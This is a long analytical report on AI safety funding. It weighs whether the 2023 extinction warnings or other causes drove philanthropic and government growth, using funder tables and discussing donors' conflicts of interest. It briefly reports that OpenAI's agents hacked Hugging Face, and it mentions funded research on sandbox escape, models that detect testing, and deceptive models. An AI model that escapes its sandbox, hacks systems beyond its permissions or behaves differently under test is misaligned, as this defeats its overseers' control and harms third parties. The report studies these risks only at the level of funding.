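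The field could also absorb more money than before. In early 2025 Coefficient Giving's technical staff concluded that better models had made safety experiments easier, and that researchers now lacked money and colleagues more than ideas. They published a detailed call for proposals and simplified grant approval. MATS, the mentoring programme that the Long-Term Future Fund had supported under its earlier name, began with five fellows and now takes around 100 at a time. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*.

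Neither Berger nor Oehlsen mentions the 2023 warnings as a reason. Some of the experts whose forecasts impressed Oehlsen may have signed them, but she was describing a change in their expectations that came largely from watching the technology. The third reason is harder to separate from the warnings. Some of the researchers the larger organisations hired may have entered the field because Hinton and Bengio made it respectable.

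### The newer funders

The largest newcomer is the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. Olson (2026) reported in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the foundation's 26% stake in the company was worth about $130 billion in October. Giving $250 million to AI safety in 2026 would use about 0.2% of that. The foundation took its present form when OpenAI reorganised in 2025, which explains the timing of its arrival better than any warning does.

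Its programme on AI resilience, run by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, covers defence against biological and cyber attacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Only the work on models is clearly safety research, though some of the biological and cyber work may also help prevent severe harm. In June 2026 the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. It had not published a list of recipients by 1 November, and researchers have no way to apply.

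Astralis is a British non-profit with a Swedish sister foundation. It had started by early 2025 and pools money from more than a dozen donors in several countries, none of whom dominates. It aims to fund neglected work, particularly on cooperation with Asian countries, including China, and on AI safety and governance in Europe. Its grantees include the Singapore AI Safety Hub and a team of lawyers working on the EU. Much of this is policy work and training. The $100 million in its row is also what it hoped to "mobilize" in 2026, which may include money it has raised but not yet given out.

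Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, promised €50 million over three to seven years when he launched the GTR AI Safety Fund on 14 September 2026. That is between €7 million and €17 million a year. The fund supports people at any stage of their careers who work on risks such as loss of control, cyberattacks and the concentration of power. His sister Lisa Beckers, who runs the foundation behind it, said the field needed more people and "more independent capital to support them". The siblings started the foundation in 2023 and had already supported Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. They are among the few known donors who may have entered the field because of the 2023 warnings, but neither the timing nor Lisa Beckers's explanation establishes that they did.

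Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models, announced a $5 million fund the next day. The company invites research on misaligned models, models that detect when they are being tested, and "sandbox escape", in which an AI breaks out of the closed environment where it is supposed to run. Mercor may provide part of the $5 million as time from experts on its platform instead of cash.

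If Humanity AI spends its $500 million evenly over five years, it will spend $100 million a year, as much as Astralis hoped to raise in 2026. But Manifund has no entry for the coalition, and little of the money would count as safety research funding because the coalition focuses on civil society.

### Pledges that faded

The Navigation Fund, cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced that it would give $20 million a year to AI safety. That would have been about a quarter of the 2023 funding that McAleese counted from the three established funders. Manifund concluded that the money seems never to have materialised, and the announcement is no longer on the foundation's website.

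Some older sources of small grants shrank while total giving grew. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024, but its public records list only $1.2 million for 2025, and it closed in August 2026. Its managers partly blamed friction within their parent organisation over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy. A successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $0.9 million of the Long-Term Future Fund's remaining money. In 2023 some of the same managers announced a separate AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which has published no grants of its own, though it put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons. The Future of Life Institute has paused its doctoral fellowships while it reassesses them.

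BlueDot has taken over some of this work. By November it had made more than 1,200 grants, nearly all of them in 2026, averaging about $7,000 each.

### How much of the money comes from AI companies

Moskovitz and Tallinn, the two largest individual donors to AI safety, were both early investors in Anthropic, one of the companies whose products the field studies. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares in 2025 to a non-profit, which they have not named, to avoid profiting personally. It is not public how much of Coefficient Giving's budget, if any, comes from those shares.

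FTX had also bought Anthropic shares for $500 million, and its bankruptcy managers sold them for $884 million to repay customers (Fortune, 2025). If FTX had survived and given the proceeds to AI safety, it would have given more than all the funders on Manifund's list gave in total in 2025.

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Eight months earlier, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* had valued the same promise at $37.8 billion. The company also matches its employees' donations, at three to one for some early staff, and about half of its workforce takes part.

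This wealth can explain very little of the growth recorded so far, because many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026, so some have probably donated already, but nobody has published a total for donations to AI safety. The flotation's main effect so far has been to give Oehlsen and others a reason to prepare the field for more money.

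Anthropic's own fund may do little for outside safety research. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced that 5% of the company's shares would go to a new Public Benefit Fund if stockholders agreed, and that another 2% could follow each time the company's value rose by half. At the flotation price, 5% is worth about $75 billion. But Anthropic plans to keep its safety research inside the company, and its main example of a possible use for the fund is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

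Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the leading American AI companies could generate at least $37 billion a year in donations to all causes. Even 3% of that would provide about $1.1 billion a year for AI safety, more than Coefficient Giving expected to commit to catastrophic risks in 2026. The estimate depends on share prices holding and on people keeping their promises to give. David Callahan, who edits the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that the very rich often give modestly at first because they are busy.

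### Paying the people who check the companies

A safety organisation that tests Anthropic's models may soon rely on donations from people whose wealth depends on Anthropic's share price. Even if no employee asks for anything in return, a researcher who knows that half the budget comes from Anthropic's staff might delay publishing a dangerous flaw, or never propose the project that would find it. Donors might also sincerely prefer to fund research that helps companies build AI more safely rather than campaigns to halt development.

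Holden Karnofsky, the co-founder of Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic, has acknowledged the first problem. Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company, and Karnofsky pointed out that its employees could become major donors to the non-profits best placed to do the reviewing. (He is also married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.)

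Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI, made a stronger accusation, saying that Coefficient Giving did not fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient Giving turns down many groups, so a refusal is weak evidence of that motive. But it supplies so much of the field's money that a group it rejects for any reason has few other funders to ask. Coefficient Giving has asked for more funders to "correct our blind spots". Transformer, which reported the dispute, disclosed that it gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving.

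Coefficient Giving introduced a rule in October 2026 to reduce conflicts of interest. When it or Good Ventures invests in a for-profit company working on AI or biosecurity, the shares go by default to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bed nets. If Coefficient Giving supports a law requiring safety tools, and a company that sells them becomes more valuable as a result, the profit goes to malaria prevention rather than to Coefficient Giving. It expects such investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

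The rule is sensible for its own investments, but it doesn't cover the larger conflict of interest, which comes from donors who keep their Anthropic shares and use them to fund safety work. Coefficient Giving hopes to advise more of these donors, and *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) describes it as a favourite of Anthropic's executives. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and had less at stake than the companies did.

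Some organizations have stricter rules. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. METR, which measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It has also turned down other donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI does accept money from AI companies. When Transformer asked in March, the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI had no published policy on gifts from the companies' employees.

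If every organisation followed Astralis, the field would lose much of the money it expects. Berger defends philanthropy on the grounds that governments move slowly, their safety institutes have struggled to keep staff, and companies should not regulate themselves. This is a good argument for outside money, but a weaker one when that money comes from the companies' own shareholders. The Next Web similarly pointed out that founders' shares, employees' shares and corporate budgets all come from the same few companies.

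This dependence also affects how much donors can give. AI shares tend to rise when AI advances quickly, so donors can pay for more safety research at the moment it seems most urgent. A crash in AI shares would cut donations across the whole field at once, as FTX's collapse did on a smaller scale. A law that seriously slowed AI companies could also shrink the fortunes of donors who had paid researchers to argue for it.

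### The warnings of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reported a surge in public attention to the danger. On 8 October Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

Several funders made announcements in September and October. On 9 September, Coefficient Giving opened Project Tailwind, a call for people to found new safety organisations, with possible funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million. The GTR and Mercor funds followed on 14 and 15 September, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund published its recommendations for $63 million in funding on 30 September. In October, BlueDot and the start-up investor Entrepreneurs First announced a programme for safety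 entrepreneurs, without naming a sum.

Most of this money was probably planned before the new warnings. Applications to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round had closed in April. Coefficient Giving made its record August commitments before Coxon resigned, and Tailwind grew out of plans Berger had described in March to start more organisations. Beckers had been giving to the field for up to three years, and a €50 million fund with its own application system takes more than a few days to set up. Mercor could have set up its fund faster, since the fund is small.

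The summer's security incidents are at least as likely to have prompted the newest programmes. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, over several days. Mercor lists sandbox escape among its interests, and Tallinn has promised at least $5 million towards a prize for AI companies that inspect one another's security, partly to prevent similar failures.

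Bengio's appeal may affect later spending if it leads some employees of AI companies to leave and apply to Tailwind, a programme that Coefficient Giving had already decided to fund. Tailwind offers them money to start their own projects, and Oehlsen had already written that many of them could achieve more that way.

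## How much of the growth the warnings caused

The 2023 warnings probably caused only a small part of the growth in philanthropic giving. They had more influence on governments, above all on Britain's decision to spend £100 million on safety instead of national AI capability. Any estimate is rough because several other causes contributed in the same months. The warnings' main effect may have been to change what officials and professors thought was worth doing, which funders' totals don't measure.

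### The five tests applied

In this table, "New" means that the funder had no earlier programme to compare with.

| Programme | Decided after the warnings? | Warnings named as a reason? | Above earlier trend? | Purpose changed? | Funder already convinced? | Likely part played by the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, $20m | No | No | New | No | Its partner was | None |
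| British taskforce, £100m | The purpose, not the sum | Yes | No | Yes | No | Large for the purpose, none for the sum |
| AISI from 2025, at least £60m a year | Yes | No | Slightly | Narrowed | Yes | Indirect |
| Safeguarded AI, £59m | Announced in 2024 | Unclear | New | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Canadian institute, first C$50m | Yes | No | New | No | No | Indirect, through Bletchley |
| US centre, $10m in 2024 | Yes | No sign of it | New | Later, towards security | No | Indirect at most |
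| AI Forge, no total | Yes | No | Follows earlier DARPA work | No | For military reasons | Small |
| LawZero, up to C$300m from governments | Yes | Through Bengio | Yes | No | Canada was | Large, through Bengio |
| Coefficient Giving, $409m in 2025 | Mostly | Once, among other changes | Depends on the baseline | No | Yes | Small, mostly indirect |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, $33m in 2023 | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes | Small |
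| Frontier Model Forum and OpenAI funds, $10m each | Probably | No | New | No | Some donors were | Small |
| Ten foundations, $200m | Partly | No | Unclear | No | No | Little or none |
| AISTOF, over $30m raised | Yes | No | New | No | Donors unknown | Possible |
| Schmidt Sciences' safety programme, $10m | Yes | No | New | Narrower than AI2050 | Partly | Possible |
| OpenAI Foundation, $250m expected in 2026 | Yes | No | New | No | Yes | Little |
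| GTR AI Safety Fund, €50m | Yes | No | New | No | Since 2023 at the latest | Possible |

The reasons people gave for the funding are better evidence of the warnings' effect than its timing, which is weak evidence. Only Sunak's June speech and Bengio's account of LawZero directly link a large sum to the scientists' alarm.

Among the philanthropists, Coefficient Giving comes closest to citing the warnings. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen listed what had changed since the organisation entered the field in 2015, including that Hinton, Bengio and Russell had "pivoted their work toward AI safety". But they put this after the rapid progress of AI and the company leaders' own statements, and they were describing the field rather than explaining a budget. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which invited proposals in 2025, cited steady progress and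 the belief of many researchers and developers that human-level AI would arrive within a decade. It therefore appealed to expert opinion, but mostly about how soon AI would become powerful.

The trend test counts against crediting the warnings with the growth. Open Philanthropy's grants on catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, or about 90% a year. Its giving for technical safety, security and building the field, a narrower category, grew by 109% in 2025 and should nearly triple in 2026. Growth stalled in 2023, the year of the warnings, and in 2025 was close to its pace before them.

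The warnings may still have had some effect during the stall. According to Berger, Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about half during 2022, largely because of a drop in Meta's share price, and had recovered only half of the loss by March 2024. Without the new interest in AI, the organisation might have cut its safety grants instead of holding them roughly level.

### Old funders and new ones

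New funders provided very little of the money for safety research in 2025, which suggests that the warnings did not persuade many rich people to start paying for it. The table sorts the funders in Manifund's bulletin by whether they were active before 2023. The older group consists of Coefficient Giving, Longview, Macroscopic, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the Long-Term Future Fund with its successor.

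| | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older funders | $535 million | $1,368 million | $833 million |
| Newer funders | $31 million | $484 million | $453 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1,852 million | $1,286 million |
| Newer funders' share | 5% | 26% | 35% |

The OpenAI Foundation is expected to provide more than half of the newer funders' money in 2026, and the timing of its funding results from OpenAI's reorganisation. Without the foundation, newer funders would provide 15% of the expected total.

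Lightcone Commons, BlueDot and Schmidt Sciences are among the newer funders but spend older donors' money. Counting them in the older group reduces the newer funders' share for 2026 to 22%.

The opposite error could be larger. Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million in 2025 from donors other than Good Ventures, over twice as much as the year before. That money was for all causes, and some donors had joined to fight lead poisoning or promote economic growth. Longview also passes on other people's money. If all of Longview's $60 million and a quarter of the $200 million came from people who took up AI safety after May 2023, and the bulletin's total already includes both sums, new money would make up 25% of the 2025 total instead of 5%.

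The total has other flaws that matter less. Some money appears in two rows, and some funders are missing. The total leaves out $7.1 million in grants that the Future of Life Institute made in 2025, and Halcyon Futures, which helps start new safety organisations, publishes no annual figure. The forecasts are also uncertain. An earlier 2026 edition of Manifund's bulletin estimated Longview's giving by doubling the growth in its running total between January and June, which gives about $354 million. The later edition gives $200 million. Using the higher figure would lower the newer funders' share from 26% to 24%, so even a large error in one row changes that share only slightly.

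Manifund's newer database, Trace, covers $3.5 billion in grants from more than 800 funders, going back to 2007. It could eventually show when each donor entered the field, but Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels and that some totals are guesses, because not all funders report.

Even perfect data on dates would not show why anyone gave. The calculation shows only that, by 2025, the warnings had not brought in enough new donors to rival the old ones.

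### Bounds for public money

The warnings added no new money to Britain's £100 million, but they may have redirected nearly all of it to safety. How much growth they caused therefore depends on whether redirected money counts.

The lower bound for the warnings' effect on total public funding is zero. One argument for that figure is that Canada's minister took up the idea of an institute at the Bletchley summit. Zero is harder to defend for LawZero, but Bengio might have changed his research even if he had never signed a public statement.

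The upper bound credits the warnings with every commitment after May 2023 that has a published total, including Britain's redirected fund.

| Commitment | Amount | Approximate US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| British taskforce, 2023 to 2025 | £100 million | $135 million |
| AISI, 2025/26 to 2029/30, with the October 2026 addition | £426 million | $575 million |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | $80 million |
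| Canadian institute, both commitments | C$100 million | $70 million |
| LawZero, from Canada and Germany | Up to C$300 million | $210 million |
| US centre, 2024 | US$10 million | $10 million |
| Australian institute | A$29.9 million | $20 million |
| Total | | $1,100 million |

The warnings must have caused well under $1.1 billion of the growth. The October 2026 addition for AISI followed that summer's security incidents, and much of the rest pays for running costs, not research. Counting only what governments had announced by the end of 2024 leaves about $260 million: the taskforce, Safeguarded AI, Canada's first C$50 million and the US centre. More than half of that is money Britain redirected.

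Looking only at donors might therefore miss an important part of the response. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, argues that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as Britain, Canada and others set up national programmes. This is plausible if we count the money governments announced. Britain announced £100 million for its taskforce, worth about $127 million at the time, while the three main philanthropic funders gave about $80 million in 2023. But the taskforce was to spend its money over two years, or about $64 million a year. By 2025 the philanthropists in Manifund's bulletin were giving more than six times AISI's annual budget.

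### What the rival causes predict

Each possible cause should have produced money at a different time and from different people.

| Cause | When money should rise | Who should pay | Fit with what happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' warnings | Within months of May 2023 | Newcomers, especially governments | Good for Britain, poor for donors |
| ChatGPT and later progress | After each large advance | Old and new funders alike | Good, especially in 2025 and 2026 |
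| Company leaders' own warnings | Soon after they met ministers | Those governments, and the companies | Good for Britain |
| Donors' wealth | When shares and cryptocurrencies rise | Existing donors and AI company staff | Fair |
| Recovery from the FTX collapse | From late 2022 until the gap closes | Existing donors | Good for Open Philanthropy's plans, poor for 2026 |
| Summit diplomacy | Around November 2023 and May 2024 | Governments taking part | Good for Canada |
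| National security | After incidents and new defence plans | Security and defence bodies | Good for AI Forge |

AI progress is the explanation that best fits the pattern of philanthropic giving. Donations were nearly flat in 2023 and 2024, then rose steeply as models improved. If the public alarm of 2023 had driven them, donations should have jumped first and then risen more slowly or fallen, unless donors needed two years to act.

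*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from Coefficient Giving's AI teams, reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but that a shortage of people who can find and check projects holds back most of that money. The teams expect a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year. This shortage could have delayed the warnings' effect on funding until 2025 or later. But it would equally have delayed donors who were responding to GPT-4, so it doesn't make the warnings a more likely cause of the growth.

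In Britain, it is hard to separate the researchers' influence from that of the company heads. Sunak had begun to change his tone before the extinction statement. LBC's *‘Guardrails’ will be put in place to regulate growth of AI* (2023) reported that on 18 May he promised limits on AI to protect jobs and counter disinformation. One would expect a prime minister reacting to ChatGPT to have those worries.

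At London Tech Week in June, Sunak appeared alongside Hassabis, who was advising the government. The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation* reports that when asked whether he believed in an existential risk, Sunak spoke first about jobs and misuse, then mentioned dangers that "some would call existential".

No single cause explains the growth over the whole period. Wealth and FTX explain the behaviour of existing donors, but not why a British minister moved money from one purpose to another. National security accounts for AI Forge but explains little of Tallinn's or Moskovitz's giving.

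The causes also depended on one another, so their shares need not add up to 100%. For example, a university might open a safety laboratory only because a donor offered $5 million and Bengio's signature convinced the dean that the subject was serious. The laboratory would not exist without both, so each can be credited with all of it. Much of the growth since 2023 may have happened this way, which is a good reason to distrust any claim that the warnings caused exactly 10% or 40% of it.

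### Research on warnings and money

Before a warning leads to a grant, people have to hear it, take it seriously and then win a budget. Researchers have studied some of these steps.

*Why They're Worried* (2023) reports interviews with experts who signed the pause letter. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave as expected in unfamiliar situations, would have been content if the letter drew attention to the risks, even though the pause itself failed. James Koppel, who worries most about existential risk, would do a great deal to "convince one person to take AI risks more seriously". But not all of the experts shared the letter's existential fears, and many were troubled by more immediate problems. An official who took every signature as a warning about extinction would therefore have misread some of them. The interviews cover what signatories hoped for and do not show how funders responded.

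An experiment comes closer to testing persuasion. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts each read one of four randomly assigned passages. One was by Stuart Russell, chosen partly because experts highly respect him. Another, by the computer scientist Bill Joy, warned mainly about technologies other than AI, and a third, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, described a vivid near-future scenario. The fourth, used as the baseline, was a WIRED article on preventing misuse of AI that did not discuss existential risk.

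Random assignment rules out the possibility that worried experts chose to read Russell. But the passages differ in content as well as author, so a stronger reaction to Russell's would not prove that his reputation caused it. To test that, researchers would have to show the same text with and without his name. They would also need to study people who control budgets, because an expert can become more worried without affecting funding.

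Climate research offers a longer record. On 23 June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told a US Senate committee that he was 99% confident global warming was real. Michael Oppenheimer of the Environmental Defense Fund said he had never seen an environmental issue "mature so quickly". But earlier public concern had not brought lasting growth in funding. According to a history published by the American Institute of Physics, US agencies gave more support to climate research in the 1970s as public concern about the environment grew. The researchers were too few and too disorganised to win a single national programme, so their budgets rose for a few years and then stagnated. In the 1980s the funding came under political attack.

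The comparison suggests that public concern leads to lasting funding only when someone is ready to organise it. AI safety was better placed in 2023 than climate research was in the 1970s because it already had wealthy donors and charities devoted to the subject, so Hinton's warning may have had more effect. The history also suggests that the rise in funding may not last, though one field in one country is weak evidence for a general rule.

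*A Genealogy of AI Safety* compares scientific attention with funding within the field and finds that the two rarely coincide. Interpretability received about 37 times more scientific attention than expected from its roughly $1 million in grants, while funding for governance outpaced publications. The exact multiple is unreliable because a count of grants leaves out researchers employed by AI companies. Still, the mismatch suggests that the topics scientists discuss most don't necessarily attract the most money.

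### The case for a large effect

Those who think the warnings had a large effect can argue that donor totals don't show how much the warnings did to make safety research respectable. Moskovitz and Tallinn could not achieve that by funding the research in 2019. A minister who proposed a laboratory to prevent human extinction in 2022 would have risked ridicule, but after May 2023 the minister could cite warnings from two Turing Award winners.

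The warnings may also have made academics more willing to work on AI alignment. Researchers at hundreds of institutions later applied to Britain's Alignment Project, and many professors would have hesitated to do such work if their most distinguished colleagues had dismissed it. The added interest gave donors more good projects to support, so the warnings may have caused part of Coefficient Giving's expansion, even though its leaders give other reasons.

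The argument's weakness is that better AI would also have attracted researchers. Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund were already rising in early 2023, before Hinton left Google, and nobody can say how many of the Alignment Project's applicants would have come forward if he had stayed. But the argument does explain why governments with no history in the field acted so soon, which the donors' wealth and convictions can't explain.

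### The case for a small effect

Sceptics can start by pointing out that the extinction statement came from a group that Open Philanthropy and FTX had funded. Saying the statement led to these donors' later grants would mistake a result of their funding for its cause.

The political effect also faded before most of the money arrived. Berger found that 2024 "saw less policy appetite for AI safety and security than 2023". California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required risk assessments, and the US Senate's forums on AI led to no meaningful legislation that year. A well-organised lobby against safety rules had appeared. Berger was unsure how much of this was inevitable, but wondered whether safety advocates had overstepped and helped to provoke it. If so, the warnings may have reduced public support for the field, and the gains in Britain and Canada overstate the warnings' net effect.

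This argument is convincing for philanthropists. Most of the money came from donors who had believed in the danger for years. Their giving grew fastest long after the warnings, and they explained their reasons for it in some detail. The argument is weaker for governments. Sunak had not funded safety research before, and he changed the purpose of a large fund within weeks. Philanthropic money may have helped the extinction statement reach him, but it did not determine his response.

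### Far below one third

Funders responded weakly by the scientists' own standard, which was that companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Canada offers one of the few usable comparisons. If its AI safety institute's original budget is added to what the federal agencies had been awarding for AI research, the institute accounts for about 7% of the total, less than a quarter of the target.

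The request did not apply to philanthropists, but their giving shows how far the industry is from spending a third of its research budget on safety. The $1.85 billion they expect to give in 2026 would be a third of a research budget of about $5.6 billion. Microsoft alone agreed to invest almost twice the amount of that budget in OpenAI in 2023. Berger and Oehlsen put spending on AI data centres in 2024 at more than $200 billion. Most of that is not research, but if only 1% were, a third of the research spending would be about $670 million. McAleese counted $111 million in AI safety funding that year, not including the companies' own safety teams.

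When *Science* published the scientists' proposals in May 2024, the University of Oxford's announcement compared the US centre's budget with that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which checks the safety of medicines and much of the country's food. The centre had $10 million a year to examine the world's most powerful AI systems, while the FDA had $6.7 billion, or 670 times as much.
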